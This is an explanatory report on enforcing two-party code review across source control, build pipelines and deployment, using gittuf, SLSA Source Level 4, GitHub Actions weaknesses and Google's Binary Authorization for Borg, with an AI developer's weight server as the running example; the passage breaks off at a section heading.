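Gittuf, an open-source system, stores such statements in the Git repository. Its policy lists the trusted keys and how many of them must authorise each kind of change. Its reference state log records every update to a branch or tag in a signed entry that includes the hash of the previous entry. Reviewers' approvals are attestations in the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about how people and machines produced a piece of software. SLSA defines its own attestations for source revisions, which the hosting platform can issue.

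Yelgundhalli and colleagues give an example of a rule for the branches main and prod. In simplified form, it reads:

`protect-main-prod: {main, prod} -> (2, {Alice, Bob, Carol})`

Two of the three keys must authorise any change to either branch. The same example protects the policy in a similar way. Two of three owners must sign any change to the list of owners, and two of three separate keys must sign any change to the main rule file, so no administrator alone can reduce the number of keys required from two to one.

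Suppose Alice has written the change to the weight server and Bob reviews it. The process is then:

1. Bob signs an approval containing the branch's name, the commit that main points to now, and the identifier of the file tree that the merge should produce.
2. Alice merges the change and signs a log entry recording main's new commit.
3. A verifier looks up the policy and the approvals that were in the log before Alice's entry.
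4. It checks that Alice's key is one of the three, then looks for an approval from another of them and finds Bob's.
5. It checks that the new commit contains exactly the file tree that Bob approved.

Bob approves a file tree rather than a commit because he can compute the tree's identifier before the merge, while a commit's identifier also depends on when the commit is created. His approval also names main's current commit, which prevents anyone from reusing an old approval to roll main back. But this seems to mean that his approval lapses if someone else merges first, which is a problem in a busy repository.

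Bob's approval covers the final files but not the intermediate commits, so the team still has to squash each pull request to keep those commits out of main's history.

### If an attacker controls the hosting platform

An attacker who controls the hosting platform can turn off its required approvals and put an unreviewed commit on main. Under the example policy, the attacker would also need signatures from two of the three developers. Without those signatures, anyone who checks the log will see verification fail and can identify the last valid entry.

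The attacker can't easily rewrite the log either, because every developer has a copy. If the platform shows everyone else a log without Alice's entry, Alice will notice that her copy no longer matches theirs. The platform can't add Bob's later entries to her version without his key. One honest verifier is enough to detect an unauthorised change.

Gittuf doesn't stop the platform from distributing the unreviewed commit to people who don't verify it. The build system is therefore an important place to run the check, since it can refuse to build code that fails. A first-time user of the repository also needs to get the owners' keys from a source other than the platform, or trust the keys the platform supplies.

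The threat model excludes attacks in which the platform keeps serving an old but valid version. Yelgundhalli and colleagues argue that developers talk to each other often enough to notice. This is plausible, but a build machine can't learn about newer versions this way and might keep using an old one with a known flaw.

Gittuf counts keys, so the company must make sure nobody holds two. Getting reviewers to sign is also difficult in practice. Gittuf's GitHub app makes this easier by recording GitHub approvals as attestations. But the app relies on GitHub's notifications, so a compromised GitHub could presumably report an approval that nobody gave. To protect against that, reviewers have to sign with their own keys.

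Yelgundhalli and colleagues, who designed gittuf, examined seven past attacks and concluded that it could protect against all of them, but they did not test this in a trial. They measured gittuf's overhead in the Git and Kubernetes repositories, where it added less than 4% to storage and verification took at most 0.59 seconds per push on average.

The gittuf software may not yet do everything its design describes. According to gittuf's *design-document.md*, last modified in May 2025, the program did not automatically verify new log entries from the server, so users had to run that check themselves. Full protection also requires every contributor to use gittuf. Bloomberg, the financial data company, was piloting it in 2025.

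The table compares these signatures, assuming that nobody has stolen the signing key or login.

| Signature | Who signed | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit signature with GPG, SSH or S/MIME | The committer | The committer's key signed these files, this history and this message | Who wrote or pushed the change, or that anyone reviewed it |
| Commit signature with gitsign | A person or workflow logged in under a named identity | That identity signed the commit while its certificate was valid | That the signer is the named committer, unless someone checks, or that anyone reviewed the change |
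| Platform signature on a web merge | The hosting platform | The platform created the commit | That the branch required an approval or that anyone gave one |
| Artifact signature with cosign | A build workflow or a person | The signer signed this exact artifact | Which source went into it, or that anyone reviewed that source |
| Gittuf log entry | The person or program that moved the branch | That key moved the branch to this commit | That a second person agreed |
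| Gittuf approval signed by the reviewer | The reviewer | The reviewer's key approved this change to the branch | That the reviewer read the change, or that author and reviewer are different people |
| Gittuf approval recorded by the GitHub app | The app | GitHub told the app about an approval | That the reviewer gave it, if an attacker controls GitHub |

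## Two-party review in the SLSA framework

A software company's customers can't see its branch settings, and even its own build system may have no way to check whether a rule that is on today was on last month. SLSA addresses this with levels that a repository can meet and signed statements that others can verify. The highest level for source code requires two-party review, though SLSA dropped this requirement for more than two years before restoring it.

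### How the requirement left and came back

Version 0.1 of SLSA, published in June 2021, had a single scale of four levels. Its technical part, *Requirements*, required two-person review only at the top level, SLSA 4. Two trusted people had to agree to every change before submission, and both had to use strong authentication, such as a hardware security key. The same scale also covered builds, provenance and platform security. A company that reviewed every line of its weight server's code but let builds download files from the network could not claim SLSA 4, and its lower level did not reflect the reviews.

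SLSA (2023) called this arrangement cumbersome and divided the requirements into separate tracks. Version 1.0, released in April 2023, dropped all source requirements and contained only the Build track, which covers how source code becomes an artifact. SLSA explained that the source requirements were likely to need incompatible changes to address concerns about version 0.1, and that a small, stable release was more valuable than a long wait. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* for version 1.0 stated that it did not address unauthorised source changes. Under this version, software could reach the highest SLSA level even if only its author had read the code.

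Restoring two-party review took longer than restoring the other source requirements. SLSA published a working draft of a Source track with three levels, none of which required review. SLSA later reported that the community had deferred the requirement because members couldn't agree on whether to include it. After the threat list was revised, three contributors took it up again, arguing from the new list that two-party review was the strongest control against many of the ways to modify source code. SLSA (2025) said the Source track covered more thoroughly the requirements that version 0.1 had only touched on. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, includes two-party review as Source Level 4.

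SLSA version 0.1 described its top level, which required two-party review, as one where "insider threats are ruled out". Version 1.2 claims only that two-party review makes malicious changes harder to introduce, which is more accurate because two insiders can still work together.

The authentication requirement is also weaker, because version 1.2 requires the hosting platform to authenticate people but doesn't specify how strongly. SLSA lists protection against phishing and stolen access tokens as a topic for future versions. A company that wants Level 4 to protect it against stolen accounts should therefore also require hardware keys.

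### The four source levels

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The last column shows what an engineer with permission to update the weight server's main branch could still do alone.

| Source level | Main requirement | What one engineer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system | Push any change and possibly rewrite the history |
| 2 | Preserve the history and record how each revision came to exist | Push any change, but leave a record |
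| 3 | Continuously enforce the organisation's own rules on chosen branches | Push any change that satisfies those rules |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches | Change nothing on main, unless an exception applies |

At Level 3, the organisation chooses its own rules. One organisation might only require automated tests to pass, while another also requires approval from a security team, and both could be at Level 3. To tell them apart, a consumer (anyone who uses the code) has to look at the rules each organisation claims to enforce. Level 4 is the first to require anyone besides the author to agree to a change.

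A level applies only from the revision where the organisation starts claiming it. The weight server's main branch could reach Level 4 this week even if one engineer wrote most of its code alone over the previous five years. The level doesn't cover that older code, so a company that wants two people to have agreed to all of it must review it separately.

### What Level 4 requires

Level 4 requires at least two trusted people to agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers, so a change from an outside contributor needs two approvals. A repository that requires only one approval therefore falls short of Level 4 if it accepts changes from outsiders.

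SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code. It explains that this makes the requirement less of a burden because reviewers can skip trivial matters such as variable names. Since this scope is only recommended, a review that covered nothing but variable names would not clearly violate the requirement.

The requirement applies to the final revision, so two trusted people must also agree to anything added during the review. However, Level 4 doesn't include SLSA's optional control that cancels every approval after each edit.

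An approval also applies only in a particular context, such as one branch of one repository. Suppose the weight server has an experimental branch that runs only with dummy weights. A reviewer might reasonably approve a change there that lets test machines fetch weights. If someone later moves the change to main, those machines could fetch the real weights, so the change needs a new review. SLSA still permits well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch from main.

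Finally, reviewers must be able to make an informed decision. The platform must show changes to plain text in readable form. For images and other files, SLSA only recommends an understandable display, so a platform could apparently qualify for Level 4 while showing reviewers only that a binary file had changed.

### When someone switches off the rule for one merge

SLSA requires control continuity, which means the organisation must track each rule from a specific starting revision and start again if enforcement lapses. This is needed because a record that approval is required today does not show that it was required when an earlier change entered the branch.

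Suppose the company numbers the weight server's revisions and turns on required approval when main is at revision 100. Revision 101 is the first one the rule protects. After revision 250, an administrator turns the rule off, merges her own change as revision 251 and turns the rule back on. The company can't claim Level 4 for revision 251. Continuity starts again at revision 252, the first to enter main after she restored the rule.

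Revision 252 builds on revision 251, so it still contains the administrator's change. It can apparently be claimed as Level 4 anyway, because the new count does not cover earlier revisions. SLSA also describes the claim as a summary of all the changes in a revision's history, which a reader could easily take to mean that two people had agreed to all of them.

A build system that fetched revision 250 last week and revision 252 today could get a Level 4 result both times. To discover the lapse, it would need to check revision 251 or the detailed records. SLSA does not currently require the claim to state how long continuity has lasted, although it lists this as a possible addition. Before building revision 252, the company should either remove the administrator's change or have a second person review it.

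Turning the review rule off and on again doesn't seem to break continuity if nothing is merged in between, because in SLSA's example only a revision added while the rule is off resets continuity. A merge through the bypass list should presumably count as a lapse even if the rule stays on, since the organisation has to show that it enforced the rule.

SLSA allows an exception to continuity when an organisation must remove content for legal or privacy reasons. An administrator could misuse this exception to erase evidence of an unreviewed change. SLSA recommends that the platform require a second trusted person to agree to any removal, but doesn't make this mandatory. It also lets the organisation keep the removal log private.

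### How a consumer checks the claim

The evidence begins with source provenance, a set of attestations that the hosting platform must create when the branch changes. They record how the revision was created, who was involved and which rules the platform enforced. SLSA leaves the format to each platform because GitHub, Gerrit and older systems such as Subversion work differently. To check the provenance directly, a consumer would have to understand each platform's format.

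A verification summary attestation is a simpler alternative. An authority examines the provenance and signs a statement giving the revision's source level. The build system for the weight server could check it as follows:

1. It checks the signature against a list of signers it trusts. For each signer, the list sets the highest source level that the build system will accept.
2. It checks that the attestation names the exact revision it has fetched.
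3. It checks that the repository and branch are the expected ones, so that nobody can substitute a valid attestation for an experimental branch.
4. It checks that the revision passed verification and that the attestation includes the required level.

The build system can also inspect the source provenance, but SLSA makes this optional.

The result depends on the authority that signed the attestation. SLSA warns that a summary does not protect against a malicious insider at the verifier. If an AI developer runs its own hosting platform, an administrator with access to the signing key could sign a false Level 4 claim for the weight server. The company should therefore require a second person to approve any use of that access. It should also require a second person to approve changes to the build system's list of trusted signers, since anyone who could edit the list alone could add their own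 key.

A customer relying on an outside platform has to decide whether to trust its administrators. SLSA suggests asking roughly how many people have privileged access, whether their actions need a second approval, and how the platform protects its signing keys. The platform's operator can publish its own answers or hire an auditor. Evidence given to an auditor doesn't have to be public, so the customer may have to rely on the auditor's conclusion.

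The specification is also inconsistent about how to report Level 4. The Source track's instructions for summary attestations list only the values from `SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_0` to `SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3`, and this list was still on SLSA's site in May 2026. But the section of version 1.2 that defines the attestation format gives `SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_4` as an example of a valid value.

The shorter list is probably an oversight. The earlier draft of SLSA had the same list but only three levels, so the editors may have forgotten to extend the list when they added the fourth. Until they extend it, software that follows the list strictly might reject a valid Level 4 claim.

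In version 1.2, an attestation can include the property `SLSA_SOURCE_TWO_PARTY_REVIEWED` at any source level if the code meets the two-party review requirement. Level 3 with this property seems to provide the same assurance as Level 4. A company that enforces review but doesn't yet meet all of Level 3 can also use the property to show that its code was reviewed.

### The exception for trusted robots

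Level 4 lets an organisation permanently exempt a trusted robot from two-party review. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside libraries a project uses, and programs that move code between repositories. This conflicts with version 1.2's own threat list, which advises having two people review robots' changes and removing exceptions to review rules. The advice about robots was already in version 1.1, and version 1.2 kept it while adding the exemption.

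The exception for robots is part of the formal requirements, whereas the threat list describes attacks and suggests remedies. A repository that uses the exception can therefore claim Level 4 without adopting those remedies. The summary attestation doesn't have to disclose that any robot is exempt.

SLSA's definition of a trusted robot reduces the conflict by requiring that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. SLSA suggests, for example, building the robot from Level 4 source code on a hardened build platform. Two people would then have agreed to the robot's program and, arguably, agreed in advance to the changes it makes.

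This argument is reasonable for a program that copies reviewed files without altering them, although the copied code enters a new context, where Level 4 would normally require another review. The argument is much weaker for Dependabot. If an attacker publishes a malicious version of a library that the weight server uses, an exempt Dependabot could merge the update even if its own code has been reviewed and works as designed. The argument is weaker still for an AI coding agent, because people who have reviewed its program still can't know what code it will write.

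SLSA version 1.2 is stricter about robots than the earlier draft, which defined trusted robots as programs that could "propose and/or approve" changes. The final version counts only trusted people towards the two required for review, so even an exempt robot can't supply one of the approvals.

For the weight server, the safest choice is to grant bots no exceptions. Dependabot can still open pull requests, but two people should approve each one. If a customer needs to know that no bot is exempt, the company can report this in a custom property in the summary attestation. SLSA allows custom properties if their names begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`, though each company defines what its properties mean.

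### What SLSA does not address

SLSA version 1.2 lists collusion, disguised flaws and approval without reading as threats it doesn't currently address. An older version of SLSA's *Source integrity threats* placed all three outside the specification's scope. It explained that SLSA uses agreement between two trusted people as a "proxy" for the software producer's intent.

Of the three, SLSA gives advice only on collusion. It suggests using more reviewers, or more senior ones, but warns of diminishing returns. It also doesn't address attackers who exploit flaws in the hosting platform's software. For these threats, a company needs defences beyond Level 4, such as monitoring what the weight server does after deployment.

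A source level also does not cover a program's dependencies. SLSA rates each piece of software separately so that a project can reach a higher level without waiting for all of its dependencies to improve.

### Who can show Level 4 today

It is unclear whether any platform or project can currently show that it meets Level 4. Many companies enforce required approvals, but under SLSA a revision without a summary attestation is at Level 0. A company could therefore have two people review every change and still have no Level 4 claim that anyone else can check.

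The SLSA project has developed a proof-of-concept tool for GitHub. SLSA reported that its contributors had reviewed the design and considered it a reasonable model for the Source track, but that the tool needed more work before it would be safe and easy to use. In an example in SLSA version 1.2, a consumer trusts the tool only up to Level 3. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists issues labelled "readiness-pilot" for the project's source-tool program. The label may mean that the project is preparing for a trial, but it isn't evidence that anyone has reached Level 4.

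In the example, the consumer accepts summaries signed by a workflow in the SLSA project's GitHub repository, under any tag that looks like a version number. Anyone who could create such a tag with a modified workflow could presumably issue false summaries, so the consumer relies on that repository's controls as well as those of the repository it is checking.

An assessment against SLSA 4 from version 0.1 can't establish Source Level 4 in version 1.2, which has different requirements for continuity and attestations. SUSE, the Linux company, for example, assessed its build service against the version 0.1 level, which combined source and build requirements.

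### Projects with one maintainer

According to SLSA, two-party review is often one of the first controls that large companies enable, but it can be very difficult for small projects. SLSA therefore requires it only at Level 4, the highest level, so that a project with a single maintainer can still reach Levels 1 to 3. To meet Level 4, that maintainer would need to find another person they trust.

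This answers the objection only in part. A maintainer can gain recognition for preserving history and enforcing tests, but a customer that insists on Level 4 will still exclude the project, however careful its maintainer is. An AI developer using such a library could instead review each update itself, so that two of its own engineers agree to the update before it is added to the weight server's repository. The library would still not be at Level 4.

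SLSA forbids people from approving their own changes from a second account. This rule is harder to check in open-source projects because SLSA permits anonymous and pseudonymous contributors. A company can compare accounts with its staff records, but someone using an open-source project may have no reliable way to tell whether two pseudonymous accounts belong to different people.

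## How build pipelines let unreviewed changes through

Source Level 4 covers the code in the repository, not the build. The pipeline that compiles the weight server runs programs from many places, holds passwords and signing keys, and produces the deployed image. Someone who can influence the pipeline can therefore bypass review without changing main. They could alter the image during the build, or use a credential taken from the pipeline to upload their own image.

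### What goes into a build

On GitHub Actions, a workflow file lists jobs, and each job is a series of steps. A step either runs a command or calls an action, a reusable component that often comes from another project. GitHub calls the machine that runs a job a runner. The result depends on all of these:

artifact = build(source, workflow, parameters, dependencies, actions, cache, runner)

Reviewing the weight server's code settles only the source. The company has to ask of every other input whether a second person approved it.

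| Input | Where it comes from | Has a second person approved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source revision | The branch or commit chosen for the run | Yes on a protected main branch, no on an engineer's own branch |
| Workflow file | Usually the commit that triggered the run | Only if that commit went through review |
| Parameters | A form that someone fills in to start a run by hand | Usually not |
| Dependencies | A package registry | Often only the version number, unless the repository also records a hash of the contents |
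| Third-party actions | Other people's repositories | Often only the name and tag |
| Cache | Files that an earlier run saved | No |
| Runner | The hosting platform or the company's own machines | Perhaps the original setup, but not what earlier jobs left behind |

Two people can agree on a rule, such as the hash that a library must match, and the pipeline can enforce it, so a second person doesn't have to inspect every download.

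### Running code before anyone has approved it

Automated tests are most useful before a review, so pipelines routinely run code that no second person has approved. This is reasonably safe if the run can't access anything valuable. GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` trigger runs an outsider's proposed change without the repository's secrets or write permissions, but the similarly named `pull_request_target` runs with the repository's own token, its secrets and access to the main branch's cache.

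Projects use `pull_request_target` for chores such as labelling pull requests. If the workflow also downloads and runs the proposed code, an outsider's code gets all of the workflow's privileges before anyone has read it. According to GitHub (2026), this mistake has been the root cause of multiple supply-chain incidents. OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, had already included attackers' code running in pipelines in its 2022 list of ten CI/CD risks.

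The defence is to run proposed code only in jobs that have no access to secrets. GitHub goes further and advises projects not to use `pull_request_target` at all.

Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has always taken the workflow file for the `pull_request_target` trigger from the default branch, usually main, so a flawed copy of the file on an old branch no longer runs (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). In June 2026, GitHub also released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard action for downloading a repository's code. This version blocks common forms of the mistake unless the workflow's owner opts out.

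These changes protect mainly against outsiders. An engineer with write access can push a branch that contains an edited workflow file. GitHub (2026) explains that the platform normally ran the version of the file in the triggering commit. Requiring approval for changes to main doesn't stop her, because she never changes main. If the repository's secrets are available to every branch, her workflow can use them.

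For the weight server, the company should therefore give signing and publishing credentials only to runs from the protected branch. In March, GitHub (2026) announced plans for scoped secrets, which would tie a credential to a specific branch, environment or workflow, so that a modified workflow would not receive it.

GitHub has since introduced workflow execution protections, which let administrators list who may trigger workflows and through which events. GitHub says they were generally available by late September 2026. They can stop a contributor from starting a sensitive workflow only if an administrator writes the rules. By default, anyone with write access can still trigger workflows.

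GitHub also now holds some suspicious runs in public repositories until a collaborator with write access approves them in a logged-in web session (GitHub (2026)). This should stop someone who has stolen only an access token. An insider already has write access and a web login, so she may be able to approve her own run. The weight server's repository is private, so it wouldn't get this protection.

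### Third-party steps and movable tags

Suppose the weight server's workflow calls an action by the tag "v4". Two engineers approved that line, but whoever controls the action's repository can move the tag to different code. The next build runs code that neither engineer has seen, with access to the job's secrets. The attack on tj-actions/changed-files worked this way.

The workflow can instead name the action by its full commit hash, a practice called pinning. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), GitHub describes pinning as the only way to use an action as an immutable release, and offers policies that can require it. But a pinned action may still call other actions by tag. GitHub's March roadmap proposed a lock section in the workflow file that would also fix the hashes of these indirect dependencies, so that any change to them would appear in a pull request.

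Tags sometimes move, although most repositories never alter one. In *Mutating the "Immutable"*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026) compared successive snapshots of public repositories in the Software Heritage archive. They found 10.2 million altered tags in about 189,000 repositories, or 0.41% of those with at least one tag and two snapshots. About 626,000 of the alterations were moves, and 68% of the moves changed the files. Many were probably honest corrections. The count misses any tag that someone moved and restored between two snapshots, as an attacker might.

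Their study also found 32 packages in Nixpkgs, a large software collection, that referred to altered tags, and confirmed build errors in seven. Nix checks source code against a recorded hash and refuses to build if the code has changed, which keeps maintainers from shipping unexpected changes.

A pinned action doesn't receive fixes automatically. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* gives a recent example. When GitHub extended the safer `actions/checkout` behaviour to older versions, workflows that followed a tag such as "v4" received it at once, while those pinned to a hash needed an update.

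Someone therefore has to propose updates, and a second person has to approve them. Dependabot can propose them automatically. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) found Dependabot in 69.2% of the workflow histories it examined. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited by default until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. The delay gives other people time to notice a malicious release, but a reviewer who sees one long hash replaced by another still has to look up what changed.

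### Shared caches and long-lived runners

A cache saves files, such as downloaded libraries, so that later runs don't have to fetch or compile them again. If an unreviewed run can write to a cache that a release build reads from, it can affect the release. Reviewers can't see this in the pull request because the altered files were never in the repository.

Until June 2026, GitHub let workflows write to the main branch's cache even when outsiders could trigger them. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that such workflows could now only read from it. Runs started by a push, a schedule or a manual request can still write to it. A later setting, `cache-mode`, lets a team restrict cache access for an individual workflow or job. For a program as sensitive as the weight server, it's simplest to build releases without a cache, though this is slower.

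A runner can carry changes from one build to the next. GitHub's own runners start each job on a fresh virtual machine, but companies also use their own machines and sometimes reuse them for many jobs. On a reused machine, a job that tests an unreviewed pull request could leave behind a modified compiler, which a later release build would then use.

The remedy is to destroy the machine after every job and use separate machines for releases. Deleting the job's working folder isn't enough, because the compiler and other tools are outside it.

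A fresh runner is only as trustworthy as the image it starts from and the platform that starts it. SLSA's draft Build Environment track would address this with provenance for the machine itself, recording how the build image was created and how the platform deployed it.

### Tokens that allow too much

GitHub gives each workflow a token for working with its repository. If the workflow file has no permissions block, the token gets the default permissions set for the organisation or repository, which may include write access to the whole repository. A step that only needs to upload test results could then create a release or move a tag. It couldn't push directly to a protected main branch unless the automation was on the bypass list.

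A workflow should give its token read access and add write permissions only to the jobs that need them. Even then, the steps in a job share its permissions. *Granite* (2025) presents a tool that enforces separate permissions for each step, which would let a release job publish an image without giving its test-reporting step the same permission.

An attacker also has to get a stolen credential out of the runner. GitHub's hosted runners have traditionally allowed unrestricted outbound connections. GitHub is previewing a network firewall for them, but it says the preview only logs traffic and a later version will block it. A log might help a company discover a theft, but the thief could already have used the credential by then.

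### Manual parameters and publishing passwords

An engineer who starts a release by hand may be able to choose the branch, the version or a compiler option without a second person reviewing the choice in a pull request. The company can put these options in a reviewed file and remove free-form parameters from the release workflow. GitHub's roadmap suggests limiting manual runs to maintainers. Fewer people could then misuse a parameter, but any maintainer could still do it alone.

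None of these controls matters if an engineer can upload the weight server's image directly. A registry password often works from any computer, so anyone who has it can skip the pipeline. Trusted publishing removes the need for that password:

1. The package's owners tell the registry which repository and workflow may publish it.
2. When the workflow runs, the CI/CD platform gives it a short-lived token that identifies it.
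3. The registry checks the token against the owners' rule and accepts the upload.

GitHub, which owns the JavaScript package registry npm, calls removing long-lived credentials from the pipeline the most important step against recent attacks. The old credentials keep working until the company publishing the package revokes them. Because the registry now accepts packages from the workflow, one person who can change the workflow can still publish alone.

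In May 2026, npm added staged publishing, which holds a new version until someone approves it with two-factor authentication. This option keeps a compromised pipeline from publishing by itself. It would count as two-party review only if the approver had to be someone other than the person who started the release.

### How common the weaknesses are

*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) is based on a sample of 382 workflow files, drawn from 27,863 files in 7,668 active public projects written mainly in Java, Python or C++.

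| Practice | Share of the 382 workflows |
|---|---|
| No permissions block | 71.2% |
| At least one action named by a tag | 93.7% |
| At least one action named by a branch | 12.6% |
| At least one action pinned to a commit hash | 6.3% |
| A runner label that can move to a newer image | 78.3% |
| A privileged trigger that exposes proposed code | 0% |

The figure for permissions probably overstates the danger, because some organisations make tokens read-only by default and a workflow file doesn't show that setting. Abrokwah and Ghaleb also report that 5.8% of workflows break their rule against naming actions by branch or tag, which doesn't fit the 93.7% that use tags. They may have applied the rule more narrowly than its name suggests, so their direct counts of tags and hashes are safer to use.

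If the 382 files were a random sample, up to about 0.8% of the 27,863 files, or roughly 220, could still have privileged triggers even though none turned up in the sample. One such workflow in a widely used project could affect everyone who depends on that project.

Fixing a workflow on main may leave the flaw on release branches, from which users often build older versions. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, identified 69,865 security fixes in 24,238 projects and checked whether each had reached the project's release branches. Of 474,490 release branches, 47.3% still had the flaw. The share was 74.0% among branches that contained the workflow.

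The flaw remained in 91.6% of the relevant branches for unpinned actions and 33.0% for dangerous triggers. GitHub's December 2025 change to `pull_request_target` should have made many of those old triggers harmless. The results depend on an automated scanner, but when two of the researchers checked 200 files by hand, 96.8% of its findings were correct.

These percentages describe branches left behind after a fix, so they don't show how common the weaknesses are in all workflows. Both studies also cover only public repositories, so an AI developer's private pipelines could be better or worse.

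For the weight server, every branch that can produce a release should have the same controls. Securing main won't stop an engineer who can release from an old branch with a vulnerable workflow.

### What build provenance records

Build provenance records what went into a build and which system ran it, so the company can check how an image was built. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero, which differ mainly in how hard the provenance is to forge.

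At Build Level 1, the platform must generate provenance automatically, but the provenance need not be signed or complete. This helps catch mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that exists only on an engineer's laptop. It offers little protection against a deliberate attack, because an attacker could write false provenance.

SLSA Build Level 2 requires a hosted build platform that generates and signs the provenance. If someone changed the image afterwards, its hash would no longer match the signed provenance. But the engineer's build steps might be able to reach the signing key, since Level 2 doesn't require the platform to prevent this. SLSA accepts that an attack at this level may be easy, but argues that Level 2 still deters people who could lose their jobs for trying.

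At Build Level 3, the platform must prevent build steps from accessing the signing key and builds from influencing one another, even within the same project. One build therefore can't affect the next through a poisoned cache or a long-lived runner. To forge provenance, an attacker would have to exploit a flaw in the platform, which most attackers couldn't do.

The Build track doesn't require review, so a Level 3 platform will produce accurate, well-protected provenance even for unreviewed code. The company still has to compare the provenance with what it expects.

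### Rejecting an image from an unprotected branch

Suppose the engineer puts an unreviewed change to the weight server on her own branch, "new-data-centre", and runs the release workflow there. The official platform builds an image and signs its provenance. Before accepting the image, a verification program compares the provenance with a policy that two people approved.

| Check | Policy | This image | Result |
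|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Same as the hash in the provenance | Same | Pass |
| Signature | From the company's Level 3 build platform | Valid | Pass |
| Repository | weight-server | weight-server | Pass |
| Workflow | release | release | Pass |
| Branch | main | new-data-centre | **Fail** |
| Parameters | None | None | Pass |

The program rejects the image because it came from the wrong branch. A check of only the signature and the workflow's name would have missed this.

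The policy relies on main being protected, so the verifier also needs evidence about the source revision, such as a Source Level 4 summary. The policy protects the running service only if an admission check at deployment stops unverified images from starting.

In principle, the company could configure its systems so that only the official pipeline can publish to the registry, and then trust every artifact there. SLSA advises against inferring security from configuration in this way and recommends requiring an explicit attestation for each artifact.

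### Rebuilding as an independent check

Even Level 3 provenance depends on a trustworthy build platform. If intruders control the platform, they may be able to insert code into the image and sign provenance that names the right branch. Someone else can detect this if the build is reproducible.

A build is reproducible if the same source, instructions and tools always produce exactly the same bytes. The company can then build revision r on two separate systems, A and B, and require

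hash(build_A(r)) = hash(build_B(r))

If intruders have altered only system A, the hashes will differ. The company can hold the release while it investigates, although the difference alone doesn't show which system is at fault.

Many build tools write the current time or a folder name into their output, or process files in an order that varies between machines. To get identical bytes, the team has to remove these differences and use the same version of every tool and library in each build. Otherwise, builds that nobody tampered with will often differ, and people will learn to ignore the warning.

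Matching hashes prove less if the two systems share inputs. If both download the same malicious library or use the same compromised compiler, they will produce the same malicious image.

SLSA accepts reproducing a build after the fact as one way to produce trustworthy provenance. For two-party control, the original build system and the one that reproduces the build should have different administrators. Anyone who can change both systems can insert the same code in each, and the hashes will still match.

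## Checking review at deployment: Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

A company can protect its main branch and its build pipeline and still run unreviewed code, because neither controls what starts on production machines. An engineer with permission to deploy could start an image from her own laptop without merging anything or running the official build. An admission check closes this gap by testing each job when somebody asks to start it.

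Many companies control deployment only by limiting who may deploy. Guo points out in *Deploy only what you trust* that an insider with that permission can still bypass the pipeline, deliberately or by accident. A developer might deploy a test program to production by mistake, or skip the tests when in a hurry.

Deployment is also when the company first knows everything it needs to decide whether to let a program run. A program can be harmless on a test machine but dangerous where it can read model weights. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains that it is hard to write a complete policy for software without knowing where it will run and what data it will access. Google therefore enforces its policies when code is deployed and when it accesses data, rather than when it is built.

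### Google's four steps

Binary Authorization for Borg, or BAB, is Google's admission check for Borg, the system that assigns programs to machines in its data centres. Google launches more than 4 billion containers a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*. BAB depends on four steps that Google's development process includes by default:

1. **Code review.** Most of Google's source code is in one central repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. The owners of the affected system must also approve it.
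2. **Verifiable build.** An isolated build system, separate from the employees who start the builds, compiles the code and signs provenance for it.
3. **Containerised deployment.** Borg runs each program from a container image. Engineers replace the whole image instead of editing a running program, so every change has to pass through deployment.
4. **Service identity.** Each job runs under a service identity, and only the employees responsible for a service can deploy jobs under its identity.

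The check at deployment depends on the earlier steps. Google says adopting BAB was easier because most of its teams already shared one repository, one review process and one build system. A company whose teams each use their own tools would first have to standardise them or write a separate check for each team.

### An admission decision

The owners of each service on Borg must write a policy for its identity, which Google calls the service-specific policy. By default, the policy has three requirements. The code must be auditable, meaning BAB can use the provenance to trace the image back to human-readable source code. The code must also be submitted, which is Google's term for merged into the central repository. The job's configuration must have gone through the same review and submission as code.

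Borg Prime, the central controller, consults BAB before it starts a job. Borg Prime also issues the certificates that jobs use to prove their identity, so it can withhold the certificate from a job that fails. In simplified form, the default decision works like this:

```
admit(job):
    policy = policy_for(job.identity)
    for each image in job:
        if no valid provenance matches the image:
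            reject: code not auditable
        if the source is not from a location the policy allows:
            reject: code not submitted
    if job.configuration is not in the repository:
        reject: configuration not submitted
    issue certificate for job.identity
    start job
```

Suppose the AI developer in the running example has a system like Google's, and an engineer submits three jobs under the weight server's identity. Job A uses an image built from the main branch and the configuration that her colleague approved. Job B uses an image that the official build system compiled from her unsubmitted copy of the code, in which she added an address to the list of permitted services. Job C uses the same image as job A, but she adds a flag that points the server to a different list.

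| Test | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the check trace the image to its source? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the source come from submitted code? | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Is the configuration in the repository? | Yes | Not reached | **No** |
| Result | Gets a certificate and starts | Rejected | Rejected |

Job B passes the first test because the build system recorded what it compiled. Google keeps such source code for at least 18 months, even if nobody submits it, so investigators could later read the code the engineer tried to run. If she had compiled the program on her laptop, the image would have had no valid provenance and would have failed immediately. The check also has to cover configuration, because Job C's image is identical to the approved one.

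The engineer's permission to deploy the weight server doesn't help her with jobs B and C, because Google runs the check even when the person or program making the request is otherwise authorised.

The default policy in the pseudocode checks where the code came from, but not how many people reviewed it. It relies on the repository to have required approval, and Google says only that submission "generally implies" review. Code submitted without review would pass, as job A does.

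### Why the policy belongs to the identity

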